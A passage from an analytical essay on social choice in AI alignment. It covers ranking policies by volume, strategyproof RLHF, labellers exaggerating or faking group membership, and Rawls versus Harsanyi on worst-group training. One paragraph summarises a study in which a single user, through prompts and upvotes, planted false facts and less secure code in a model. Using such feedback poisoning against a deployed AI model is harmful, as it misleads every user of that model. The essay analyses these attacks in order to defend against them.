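$$J_i(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,R_i(s,a)$$

The frequencies must sum to one, and the system must enter each state as often as it leaves it. These conditions are linear too, so the possible policies form a polytope $O$, a solid with flat faces. A person's rank for a policy is the share of the polytope's volume that the person likes no better:

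$$\text{rank}_i(d) = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\{x \in O : J_i(x) \le J_i(d)\}}{\mathrm{vol}(O)}$$

Doubling someone's rewards or adding a constant changes none of these ranks.

The four models can serve as four actions in a single state, and every random mix of them is a policy. B then ranks above 80% of mixes for North and 38% for South. A mix of about 81% B and 19% C ranks above 62% of mixes for both groups, and no other mix ranks above more than 62% for both. This remains true if the developer doubles North's losses.

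With volumes in place of counts, several rules from voting theory carry over:

| Rule | What it selects | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional veto core | A policy that no coalition can block | Fast, given volume estimates |
| Max-quantile | The policy with the highest lowest rank | Fast, given volume estimates |
| Approval at level $\alpha$ | The policy that ranks above a share $\alpha$ for the most people | Easy for $\alpha$ up to $1/e$, NP-hard above 7/8 |
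| Plurality | The policy that is ideal for the most people | NP-hard even to approximate well |
| Borda | The policy with the highest total of ranks | Unknown |

NP-hard means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a practical amount of time. Alamdari and colleagues solve the approval rules with mixed-integer programming and approximate Borda with a similar program. This Borda rule ranks whole policies, unlike the Borda scores implicit in pooled comparisons of responses.

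The veto core lets $x$% of people veto $x$% of the policies. A coalition of 60% can block a policy if all its members prefer a set of other policies that fills slightly more than 40% of the volume. The algorithm finds an unblocked policy by taking $n$ people in turn and removing the policies each likes least, about $1/n$ of the volume. With ten people, one person alone is sure only to avoid the worst tenth by their own ranking, whereas six people with identical preferences are sure to avoid their worst 60%. Larger groups therefore have more influence in the veto core, whereas under max-quantile, the worst-group rule applied to ranks, adding people with the same preferences has no effect.

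### A guarantee for everyone at once

There is always a policy that everyone ranks above at least $1/e$, or about 37%, of all policies, however many people there are. The proof uses the polytope's centroid, its centre of mass. Because rewards are linear, the policies that a person likes exactly as much as the centroid form a flat slice through it. Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centroid leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. Each person therefore prefers the centroid to at least $1/e$ of all policies, whatever the direction of their slice.

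No share higher than $1/e$ can be guaranteed in general. Suppose there is one state with $\ell$ actions, and each of $\ell$ people objects to a different action. Any policy takes some action with probability at least $1/\ell$. For the person who objects to that action, at most $(1-1/\ell)^{\ell-1}$ of policies are no better, and this share approaches $1/e$ as $\ell$ grows. The example that Alamdari and colleagues give does not prove this limit. In their example, each person wants a different action, so when $\ell$ is large, a policy that takes every action with equal probability ranks above about 63% of policies for everyone.

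The idea comes from *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (2023), which studies how to divide indivisible goods. Its main guarantee is half as strong as the one for policies and depends on an unproved conjecture in combinatorics.

The guarantee is limited because the centroid doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and a different policy could be in everyone's top 1%. The max-quantile rule therefore searches for the highest rank $q$ that a single policy can reach for everyone. For each trial value of $q$, it finds the reward that each person needs for that rank, then uses linear programming to check whether one policy gives everyone at least the reward they need. Any policy with a rank of at least $q$ for everyone also has at least a fraction $q$ of the highest possible Borda total, since no rank exceeds 1.

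### Monitoring warehouses

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can check one of five warehouses at a time. An unchecked warehouse can go from normal to risky, and from risky to having an incident. Each simulated person cares about certain warehouses, and the researchers multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor. They rescaled everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1 before measuring results. The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when everyone does equally well. Nash welfare here is the geometric mean of people's results, and higher is better.

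| Rule | Gini, five symmetric people | Nash welfare, five symmetric people | Gini, ten people | Nash welfare, ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (highest sum) | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Egalitarian (highest minimum) | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

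In the symmetric case, each of the five people cared about a different warehouse. The ten people each cared about a random subset of warehouses. The utilitarian rule almost ignored one person. With ten people, max-quantile gave the most equal results but slightly lower Nash welfare than Borda, though the difference was little more than one standard error.

These results show how much harm arbitrary units can do, but they don't show that volumes are needed to prevent it. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules used the randomly scaled rewards, while the scores used rescaled ones. A fairer comparison would have included both rules with rewards rescaled from 0 to 1. The egalitarian rule would probably then have done very well with the five symmetric people, since it would have maximised the lowest of the numbers that the Gini index compares.

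### What volume measures

Volume depends on how the designer describes the actions. Suppose a system has one state and two actions, and one person wants the first action while another wants the second. Max-quantile gives each action a probability of 50%. If the designer lists the second action twice under different names, the policies form a triangle instead of a line, and in most of the triangle the two copies together have more than half of the probability. A policy that takes the first action with probability $p$ ranks above $1-(1-p)^2$ of the triangle for the person who wants that action, and above $(1-p)^2$ for the other person. These ranks are equal when the copies together have a probability of about 71%. With ten copies, the figure is 93%. Both people still get a rank of 50%, so the guarantee holds even though the person who wants the first action now does far worse.

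*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) recommends that adding a near-copy of an option should never change the result, a property called independence of clones. Exact copies are easy to handle by merging them first, as *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) does for reward learning. That paper concentrates on approximate copies because two responses from a language model are rarely identical. With approximate copies, a designer would again have to decide what counts as close, and the volumes would depend on that decision. The zero-one rule avoids this problem because it uses only each person's best and worst outcomes.

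It is also hard to see why a person's claim should depend on how many bad policies exist. For a language model, each state is the text so far and each action is the next token, so policies that write gibberish take up nearly all the volume. Everyone would rank any fluent policy above almost all of these, so the ranks would hardly distinguish a policy that serves South from one that doesn't. A designer could compute ranks only among policies that people might seriously consider, but would then have to choose which policies to include.

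Ranks also leave out how much is at stake. If x and y are the only actions for the kindergarten, max-quantile chooses each with probability one half, so the sick child dies with a probability of one half to give four children a chance of one more toy. This happens because the rule ignores units. If doubling one person's rewards doesn't change a rule's answer, the rule can't give that person more weight for having twice as much to lose.

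*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses a rule for language models that needs no volumes. It looks for a lottery over statements in the "ex-ante core", which means that no coalition could use its proportional share of the probability to make one member better off and none worse off. For example, a coalition of 30% of people could control 30% of the probability. Changing the unit of someone's utility or listing a statement twice doesn't affect this test. The test does require a zero point, because the other 70% of the probability counts as zero utility for the coalition's members.

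### Choosing the effects first

A 2026 approach keeps the sizes of people's utilities but makes the trade-offs between them easier to see. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* considers a model that repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two patients who need a kidney. Let $\alpha_z$ list the differences between the two options' features in query $z$, and let $\theta_n$ list how much person $n$ values each feature. If the model picks the first option with probability $p_z$, its impact is

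$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z\,(p_z - \tfrac12)\big]$$

and person $n$'s welfare, compared with choosing at random, is $\theta_n \cdot \psi$. One short vector therefore contains everything about the model that affects anyone's welfare. The possible impacts form a convex polytope, so maximising a weighted sum of people's welfare over them is a linear problem. The paper's main theorem shows that exactly one setting of the model's parameters produces each impact in the interior, provided that the queries vary every feature. The developer can thus choose the effects first and then find the model.

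Suppose two kinds of query are equally common and the possible impacts form a square, with both coordinates between −0.5 and 0.5. North values the two features at (3, 1) and South at (−2, 1). With equal weights, the best impact is (0.5, 0.5). This gives North a welfare of 2 and South −0.5, which is worse for South than if the model chose at random.

The developer can set a floor on each group's welfare. With a floor of 0, the best impact is (0.25, 0.5), which gives North 1.25 and South 0 and lowers the average from 0.75 to 0.625. The floor has the same effect as raising South's weight from 0.5 to 0.6, except that at that weight several impacts tie for best, and the floor determines which one is chosen. The paper proves that, in general, a welfare floor gives extra weight only to people who would otherwise fall below it. Diana and colleagues' cap on group losses works the same way.

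The framework doesn't remove the scale problem. If South's values double to (−4, 2), the best impact without a floor becomes (−0.5, 0.5), which reverses every decision of the first kind. Doubling doesn't change the meaning of a floor of 0, or of a floor set as a fraction of the most a person could gain. But the developer still maximises a weighted sum above the floor, and that sum depends on the units.

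One method that ignores units is to draw a person at random for each query and decide as that person would. A single fixed model can reproduce the expected welfare of this lottery, or come as close as the developer likes. The method can do very badly when a few people care a great deal and most others weakly disagree, and the paper proves that there is no limit to how large a share of the attainable welfare it can lose. The actual losses on four sets of human choices were smaller:

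| Choices | Welfare lost by the lottery | Average majority margin | Accuracy of fitted preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Responses from language models | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The margin is the gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a query, so the lottery had a larger disadvantage where people agreed less. The last column shows how often each person's fitted preferences correctly predicted choices that were not used in the fitting. For the trolley problems, the predicted probabilities had an average loss of 1.005 nats, which is worse than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%. The 41.8% is therefore weak evidence of what those people wanted.

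The data on responses from language models come from 2,387 annotators. Maximising the equally weighted sum, standard RLHF and the lottery each left some annotators worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Welfare floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of the loss came from a small number of people with unusual preferences. The size of the loss again depends on the unit fitted to each person's choices.

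## Misreporting preferences to steer a trained model

Arbitrary units do more harm when people can choose them to their own advantage. In the four-model example, suppose the developer asks both groups to report their losses, and North triples its figures, reporting 0.30 for A, 0.66 for B, 1.14 for C and 1.08 for D. Worst-group training now picks A, North's favourite, instead of C. North's real loss falls from 0.38 to 0.10, and South's rises from 0.40 to 0.60.

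A training method is strategyproof if nobody can gain from a lie like this. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define the property for labellers, the people who compare a model's responses. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ by labeller $i$'s true preferences, and let $\hat\pi(x_i, x_{-i})$ be the policy that training produces when labeller $i$ reports $x_i$ and the others report $x_{-i}$. If $x_i^*$ is the truthful report, the method is strategyproof when

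$$J_i\big(\hat\pi(x_i^*, x_{-i})\big) \ge J_i\big(\hat\pi(x_i, x_{-i})\big)$$

for every labeller, every lie $x_i$ and every set of reports from the others. Honest labellers then have no need to guess what anyone else will say. If a lie can gain at most $\varepsilon$, the method is $\varepsilon$-strategyproof.

Researchers who train neural networks to run auctions use "regret" in a different sense, to mean the most a bidder can gain by lying. They search for the most profitable lie and add a penalty for it to the training loss. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that this search can miss the best lie, so a network that looks strategyproof in training may fail against a more thorough search. A developer who tested an AI training rule this way would face the same risk.

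### Exaggeration under each rule

The table shows the factor by which a group must multiply its losses to get its favourite model if the other group reports honestly. For the two rankings, a group gets its favourite if that model ranks above every other model.

| Rule | Honest result | North's factor to get A | South's factor to get C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | A | None needed | 1.6 |
| Lowest worst-group loss | C | 2.73 | None needed |
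| Lowest worst-case regret | B | 1.67 | 4 |
| Intersection ranking, weights 0.4 to 0.6 | A and B unranked, C and D below B | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| Pareto ranking | All four unranked | Impossible | Impossible |

Minimizing the worst regret doesn't protect against exaggerated losses, because multiplying a group's losses also multiplies its regrets. If South reports five times its true losses, B's worst regret becomes 0.50 and C's stays at 0.28, so the developer picks C instead of B. South could also get C by misreporting only its loss for C. If it reports 0.15 instead of 0.40, every other model's worst regret rises above 0.28.

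The intersection ranking over weights from 0.4 to 0.6 is the easiest of these rules for North to manipulate. If North reports three times its true losses, the range is equivalent to giving South a weight between 0.18 and 0.33 on the true losses. A is the best model throughout that range, so it ranks above the other three. The rule leaves models unranked where the weightings disagree, but this doesn't prevent the manipulation, because after North's lie all the admissible weightings agree that A is best.

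Rescaling can't affect the Pareto ranking, which uses only each group's order of the models. But the ranking doesn't determine which of the four models to use, and the method of choosing may give people a reason to lie about their order. Suppose the developer picks one of the Pareto-optimal models at random. If North falsely says that it prefers C to D, both groups appear to prefer C, so D is excluded from the draw. North's expected loss then falls from 0.265 to 0.233.

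Normalising each group's losses from 0 to 1 also cancels uniform exaggeration, but a group can still lie about the models between its best and worst. If North has 51% of the people and the developer weights the normalised losses by population, the developer chooses B when the reports are honest. If North claims that B is as bad for it as C, the developer chooses A instead.

When both groups triple their reported losses, every rule gives the same result as when both report honestly. Exaggeration therefore helps only the group that exaggerates more, and a group that reports honestly on principle can lose to one that exaggerates.

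Misreporting preferences is not a concern where the developer measures losses directly, as with errors in speech recognition. Where the developer infers preferences from comparisons between responses, a labeller can exaggerate a preference by choosing the preferred response more consistently than its true strength implies. Under the Bradley–Terry model, choosing that response 95% of the time instead of 73% raises the estimated reward difference from 1 to 3.

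### Pretending to care about something else

Labellers can also misstate which qualities they care about. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a labeller's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. Suppose there are two features, detail and humour. Response $a$ has 0.5 of each, and response $b$ has 0.75 of detail and no humour. The first labeller cares only about detail, with weights (1, 0), and the second cares about both, with weights (0.5, 0.5).

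MaxMin-RLHF maximises the lower of the two rewards, so it picks $a$, which gives both labellers 0.5. Suppose the first labeller falsely claims to dislike humour, with weights (1, −1). Their reported reward for $a$ falls to 0, so the method picks $b$, which raises the first labeller's true reward to 0.75 and lowers the second's to 0.375. If the policy can choose at random, it picks $b$ with probability 4/7 after the lie, and the first labeller's expected true reward still rises, to 0.64.

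The same lie works against pessimistic social welfare, an earlier method that maximises a cautious estimate of the labellers' average reward. If the second labeller cares only about humour, then with honest reports $a$ has a total reward of 1 and $b$ has 0.75. After the first labeller's lie, $a$ appears to have 0.5, so the method chooses $b$.

A single labeller who misreports their preferences can do far more damage, even among many others. In a numerical version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, 100 labellers each get a reward of about 0.01 from response $a$ and nothing from $b$, while another gets nothing from $a$ and 0.001 from $b$. Response $b$ also has a feature that nobody cares about. If the last labeller reports the strongest possible preference for that feature, $b$ narrowly wins, and the total true reward falls from about 1 to 0.001. This happens however many comparisons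 each person supplies.

This lie succeeds because the method accepts reported preferences 100 times as strong as the other labellers' real ones. Scaling everyone's weights to the same length would stop this lie but not the one about humour, which still makes pessimistic social welfare pick $b$ when the liar's weights shrink to (0.71, −0.71).

### The 1/k limit

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best attainable total reward. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, by which any strategyproof voting rule that allows at least three candidates to win is a dictatorship, meaning that it always elects one particular voter's favourite.

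The theorem applies to training because an election can be turned into a training problem. Each candidate becomes a response with its own feature, and each voter becomes a labeller who gets a reward of 1 from their favourite response, just under 1 from their second choice and almost 0 from the rest. The response that training selects is the winner, so a strategyproof training method would give a strategyproof voting rule. By the theorem, such a method must either follow a single labeller's preferences or only ever choose between two responses, which works badly when everyone dislikes both.

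Suppose the method follows only the preferences of the first of ten labellers. That labeller's favourite response may be everyone else's last choice, while the first labeller's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The method then picks a response with a total reward of about 1, when the second choice would have given almost 10.

Drawing the dictator at random is subject to the same limit. Suppose ten labellers have ten different favourites but share a second choice that each likes almost as much. The lottery always picks one of the favourites, with a total reward of about 1, although the shared second choice would give almost 10. A version of the theorem for random rules also allows rules that choose between two fixed responses, but when there are many responses, those two will rarely include the good one.

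The limit applies to the worst case over all possible preferences, and results with real preferences may be much better. On four sets of real choices, the random lottery in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* lost only a limited share of the best attainable welfare. A developer who reliably knows what people's preferences look like can also use methods that are strategyproof only for preferences of that kind.

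### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues use this possibility in a method they call the pessimistic median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates):

1. Fit a set of feature weights to each labeller's comparisons, with a margin of error around them.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights. The margins of error make this a range of possible medians.
3. Score each policy by its lowest reward over that range, and choose the policy with the highest score.

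Suppose five labellers give a feature weights of −3, −2, −1, 1 and 2. The average is −0.6 and the median is −1, so either way the policy should avoid the feature. If the last labeller reports 20 instead of 2, the average becomes 3, but the median is still −1. That labeller can move the median only by reporting a weight below −1, which moves it further from their true weight of 2.

With exact weights, the method is fully strategyproof under its assumptions. With estimated weights, noise can flip the sign of a median, so a labeller can sometimes gain by exaggerating in the direction of their true preference. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this doesn't worsen their bound on lost welfare, since it only helps protect a correct sign from noise. With probability at least $1-\delta$, labeller $i$ can gain at most

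$$c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ the number of comparisons per labeller and $c$ a constant. $\kappa_i$ is smaller when the labeller's comparisons cover everything a policy might do. Covering only what the best policy does is not enough, because a lie could lead to a very different policy.

The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

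$$c\sqrt{\frac{d\ln(k/\delta)}{k}} + c\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. More labellers shrink the first term but raise the second. To double the number of labellers without raising the second term, the developer needs about four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

The method avoids the $1/k$ limit only because it assumes that a policy can set each feature independently of the others. That assumption often fails for language models, since a response can't be both very short and very thorough. Suppose a response must be one or the other, and three people value shortness and thoroughness at (2, 1), (1, 3) and (4, 3). The medians are 2 for shortness and 3 for thoroughness, so the model writes thorough responses. If the first person reports (4, 1), the median for shortness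 rises to 4 and the model writes short responses, which that person prefers, so exaggerating is again beneficial.

The proof of the welfare guarantee also depends on the median approaching the average as the number of labellers grows. This happens when preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, but not when a few people care far more than the rest. In the earlier example of the chatbot for college applicants, suppose 80% of labellers give mentions of the Pell Grant a weight of −1 and 20% give them +10. The average is 1.2, but the median is −1 however many labellers there are, so the chatbot would not mention the grant to the students who need it.

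### Voting on each query

*Algorithmic Impact* achieves strategyproofness in its own setting of repeated choices between two options. The developer records only which option each person prefers in each query. It can settle the query with any rule under which extra support never makes an option less likely to win and unanimous support makes it certain to win. Majority voting and following a randomly drawn person's preference both qualify. People can't exaggerate a vote, and voting for the option they like less can hurt them but never help them. The developer must fix any weights on people before the reports arrive, but people can safely tell the truth without knowing the weights.

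The paper describes strategyproof methods in general as offering each person a menu of possible model behaviours. Other people's reports determine what is on the menu, and the method must give each person their favourite behaviour from it. Lying can't change a person's own menu, so it can't get them a behaviour they like better.

Ordinary RLHF is strategyproof in this setting if labellers always pick the option they prefer and the queries the model receives in use match those in training. The model then chooses each option as often as the labellers did. Developers of language models, however, usually push the model towards the responses with the highest reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that the Borda count implicit in standard RLHF can then give labellers a reason to lie.

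Suppose annotators compare the four models, and 55% of the annotators live in South. If they all answer honestly, C gets a Borda score of 0.55 and B gets 0.48, so C comes first. If North's annotators pretend to prefer B to A, B's score rises to 0.63 and B comes first, which cuts North's loss from 0.38 to 0.22. South's annotators could undo this by pretending to prefer A to B.

Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the labels on each comparison with the majority's answer before training. South's annotators would then win every comparison, so neither North's lie nor its honest answers would affect the trained model.

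### Paying for the truth

Payments can make misreporting unprofitable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals to adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism to fine-tuning with several reward models. In a VCG mechanism, the developer picks the option with the lowest total reported loss and charges each participant for the harm their participation does to the others.

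With honest reports in the four-model example, the developer picks A. If South reports double its true losses, the developer picks C. South gains 0.20 from the change but must pay 0.28, because its report raised North's loss from 0.10 to 0.38, so lying leaves South worse off by 0.08.

This requires measuring losses and money in a common unit. If a pound matters less to people in North because they are richer, North can afford to report larger losses, and the developer will mistake its wealth for greater need. The mechanism also minimises the sum of the losses, so it doesn't ensure truthful reports under worst-group training. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, so their method avoids them.

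Peer prediction pays labellers according to how their answers relate to other people's. In the simplest version, two people earn a bonus if they agree, which encourages someone with an unusual taste to guess what the majority will say. Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, corrects for this by also asking people to predict everyone else's answers and paying more for answers that are more common than predicted. Both assume that labellers want the money more than they want to change the model, so a bonus of a few pence won't deter a company that wants a chatbot to recommend its products.

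Adjusting pay can't discourage misreporting by users who rate responses for free. *Users as Annotators* (2025) instead shows them responses from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to pick the better model's response. This should reduce the influence of careless users. But a user with an agenda could keep their influence by answering honestly on most topics and lying on one, and a user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style would lose influence.

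### False members and split groups

People can also steer a model by lying about which group they belong to. Suppose 90 annotators live in North and 10 in South, and the developer uses worst-group training. If ten people from North register as living in South, the reported loss for South becomes the average of the two groups' losses, which is 0.35 for A, 0.36 for B, 0.39 for C and 0.415 for D. The rule now picks A instead of C, although everyone has reported their losses truthfully. Any method that gives extra weight to small or badly served groups creates this incentive, and fewer impostors are needed to shift the result when the group is smaller.

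Some people paid to train AI already fake their location. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for Outlier and similar platforms. Workers in countries such as Kenya use accounts registered in Europe or North America and hide their location with internet connections there. One dealer claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day, and another contact complained that the platform had blocked 40 of his. Outlier says it verifies every contributor's identity and investigates suspicious accounts.

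These workers want higher pay, and AlgorithmWatch doesn't report that any of them tried to influence a model. But the accounts would work equally well for someone who wanted to. Even if nobody tries this, a developer who weights annotators by country could give a Kenyan's answers the weight meant for a Spaniard's.

Groups may also gain by splitting. If every group has equal weight in the average, South can raise its weight from one half to two thirds by registering as two groups, which moves the choice from A to C. This kind of split doesn't affect worst-group training when both halves have the same losses as the whole, because the maximum loss stays the same. But it can change the result when the halves differ. People in the west of North, whose loss under C is 0.52, would gain from being recognized as a separate group, because the rule would then pick D. Their claim might well be justified,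 but the developer can't tell from the request alone.

### Whether people do this

People change their behaviour when they know it will train an AI. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. In five experiments, people who believed they were training an AI to make offers acted to make it fairer, even when they would never benefit from the training themselves. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports that each experiment had about 200 to 300 participants, who were willing to give up a few dollars to make the AI fairer.

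*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found similar behaviour in a randomised trial with 750 music listeners. Those who expected personalised recommendations changed which songs they liked and how long they listened, based on how they thought the algorithm worked. Both experiments show that people will choose answers for their effect on a system, though neither shows people lying to gain an advantage over others.

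A common reply is that labellers rarely know or care how developers use their answers. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this. Most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI without reading how they would be used, and behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Only those who read the information rejected unfair offers more often. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, which summarises interviews with more than two dozen annotators, describes deep secrecy about what the work was for.

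Developers may also give labellers little opportunity to pursue their own agendas. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI hired labellers for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. The researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and tended to turn down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This limits manipulation by labellers, but it does so by replacing their preferences with the developer's.

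For paid labellers, carelessness is probably a bigger problem than strategic misreporting. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels don't express a real preference. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

The reply is much weaker for people who have a reason to pay attention. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user, with only prompts and upvotes or downvotes, could make lasting changes to a model for everyone. The user gets the model to produce a false claim some of the time and upvotes those responses. In the experiments, this planted invented facts and false financial news, and made the model write less secure code. The more people rely on a model, the more a company, government or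 campaign could gain from doing this, and it would take only a few determined people.

The risk is probably greatest when a developer formally consults groups and tells them how their reports will set the trade-off. People who know the rule can contest it, but they can also work out which false report would succeed. North's representatives would need only the table of losses to calculate that exaggerating by a little over 25% puts A first in the intersection ranking.

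## Should an AI for many people hedge or leave options unranked?

Even if every group reports its losses honestly, the developer may not know how much weight each group should get. It then has to decide whether to hedge over the possible weights or to leave some models unranked, and mathematics alone can't make that decision. The case for hedging has three premises:

1. Everyone will use the same model, so the developer has to pick one.
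2. Nobody knows the right weights, or people disagree about them.
3. The developer owes every group a justification, and the model that keeps the largest complaint as small as possible is the easiest to justify to all of them.

If these premises are true, the developer should minimise the worst-case loss, or the worst-case regret if a group's complaint is about what it gave up for others. The best-known support for the third premise comes from the philosopher John Rawls.

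### Rawls's argument for maximin

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their own wealth, talents and beliefs from them. He argues that they would use the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Worst-group training applies the same rule to losses.

Rawls did not think maximin was a good rule for uncertainty in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls considered it rational under three conditions:

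- People have little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
- The maximin option is good enough that they care little about getting more.
- Every other option could leave them in a position they could not accept.

Rawls later said that the lack of probabilities mattered less than the other two conditions. The choice behind the veil is also permanent and shapes everything people can do afterwards.

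Few AI systems meet these conditions. A developer can survey its users and retrain the model next year, and someone who gets a poor translation can try another app. A system that helps decide who gets bail or emergency treatment comes closer to meeting them, because a mistake can leave someone in jail or lead to their death.

Even then, Rawls's conditions seem to support limiting each group's loss more than minimizing the worst-group loss. Suppose a loss above 0.55 in the four-model example would mean missing more illnesses than anyone could accept. This rules out A but leaves B, C and D acceptable, and the conditions give no reason to prefer C to B. C would be the one acceptable model only if the limit were between 0.40 and 0.47.

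The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that maximin is not a rational strategy for choosing a society's principles, even behind the veil of ignorance, if the alternative maximises average utility while guaranteeing basic liberties, equal opportunities and a social minimum. Rawls needed other arguments to give the least advantaged priority beyond that minimum. For an AI system, the corresponding objective is to minimise average loss while capping every group's loss, and Diana and colleagues showed how to train for it. People would still have to agree on the cap, but they may find it easier to say what rate of missed illness is intolerable than how much weight each group should get.

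Rawls also argues from what he calls the strains of commitment. People must be able to accept the principles willingly once they learn their own position, which is hard for the badly off if they must sacrifice more so that others can do even better. By this argument, South's complaint about A is stronger than North's complaint about C, even though North gives up more under C (0.28) than South does under A (0.20). But North also has to live with the result, and being better off doesn't oblige it to accept every sacrifice that helps South, however slightly.

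### Harsanyi's objection

*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) gives the classic reply to maximin. Harsanyi, a utilitarian economist, imagines someone in New York choosing between a dull job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane could crash, maximin requires taking the dull job, however unlikely a crash is, and by the same reasoning nobody should ever cross a street.

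Harsanyi thinks the rule does no better as a principle of justice. Suppose a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. Rawls's principle favours the cancer patient, who is worse off, while Harsanyi would treat the patient who can recover. Harsanyi's most general complaint is that under Rawls's principle even a trivial interest of the worst-off person overrides the most important interests of everyone else.

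Unequal group sizes make this worse. Suppose the losses in the four-model example are rates of missed diagnosis, and that North has a million patients and South has a thousand. Compared with A, C prevents 200 missed diagnoses in South but causes 280,000 more in North. Worst-group training still picks C because it doesn't weight groups by size.

Rawls defends absolute priority for the worst-off by appealing to Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means, which he thinks we do when we deny the worst-off something because others would benefit more. Harsanyi answers that refusing someone a resource they had no prior right to is not using them. If it were, giving absolute priority to a minor need would use the people with major needs even more. Harsanyi's reply to the Kantian argument seems right, though a defender of Rawls could still appeal to the strains of commitment,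 the concern that people may be unable to keep an agreement that turns out badly for them.

Harsanyi would have people behind the veil assume an equal chance of being anyone, which leads them to maximise average utility. They would choose A if North and South are equally large. Rawls's defenders reply that it is reckless to stake basic liberties on an assumed probability when the choice is permanent. They compare maximin to insurance, which even people who normally enjoy risk buy.

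The veil alone doesn't settle the matter. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four standard rules for choosing without probabilities. Applied to someone who does not know whether they live in North or South, they give different answers:

| Rule | What it compares | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient reason | Average losses, treating both places as equally likely | A |
| Minimax regret | Largest regrets | B |
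| Maximin | Worst losses | C |
| Hurwicz's criterion | A blend of each model's best and worst loss | A, B or C |

Under Hurwicz's criterion, the weight on the worst loss has the same effect as South's weight, so the choice changes at the same points as before. Not knowing the weights therefore doesn't justify worst-case training without a further premise about how to treat ignorance. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed more about moral ideals than about decision theory. On this reading, Rawls's refusal to assign probabilities reflects autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's equal probabilities reflect an impersonal concern for everyone's utility. If so, a developer can't choose between them by improving the decision theory.

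### Does the principle apply to one AI system?

Rawls replied to the medical examples that "maximin is a macro not a micro principle". He meant it for a society's basic institutions, not for a doctor choosing which patient to treat. Harsanyi found this reply inept, because the examples work just as well for a health service that must divide its staff among hundreds of thousands of patients. He asked at what number of people morality could possibly change.

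A defender of Rawls could answer that the boundary depends on the kind of institution, not its size. A recipe chatbot used by half the world barely changes people's rights and prospects. A program that determines welfare benefits in a small country can change both, and its citizens can't opt out. On this reading, Rawls's principle applies to the welfare program but barely applies to the chatbot.

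Even for important systems, worst-group training may protect the wrong people. Rawls identifies the least advantaged by their share of goods such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, whereas worst-group training focuses on the group that the model serves worst. If a speech recogniser worked worst for a rich region with an unusual dialect, worst-group training would make it better for rich people by making it worse for poor people elsewhere, which Rawls's principle doesn't support. A developer applying that principle has to look at people's lives outside the system.

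Uncertainty and fairness are also separate reasons to use maximin. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, stresses that maximin as a standard of fair distribution is very different from maximin as a rule for uncertain choices, and gives reasons for the first that don't depend on the second. Suppose a developer picks C as insurance in case most users live in South. If a reliable count then shows that only 40% of users live there, that reason is gone, and A has the lowest average loss. A developer who picked C because South is worse off has no reason to change. The training objective is the same in both cases, so the developer has to state its reason.

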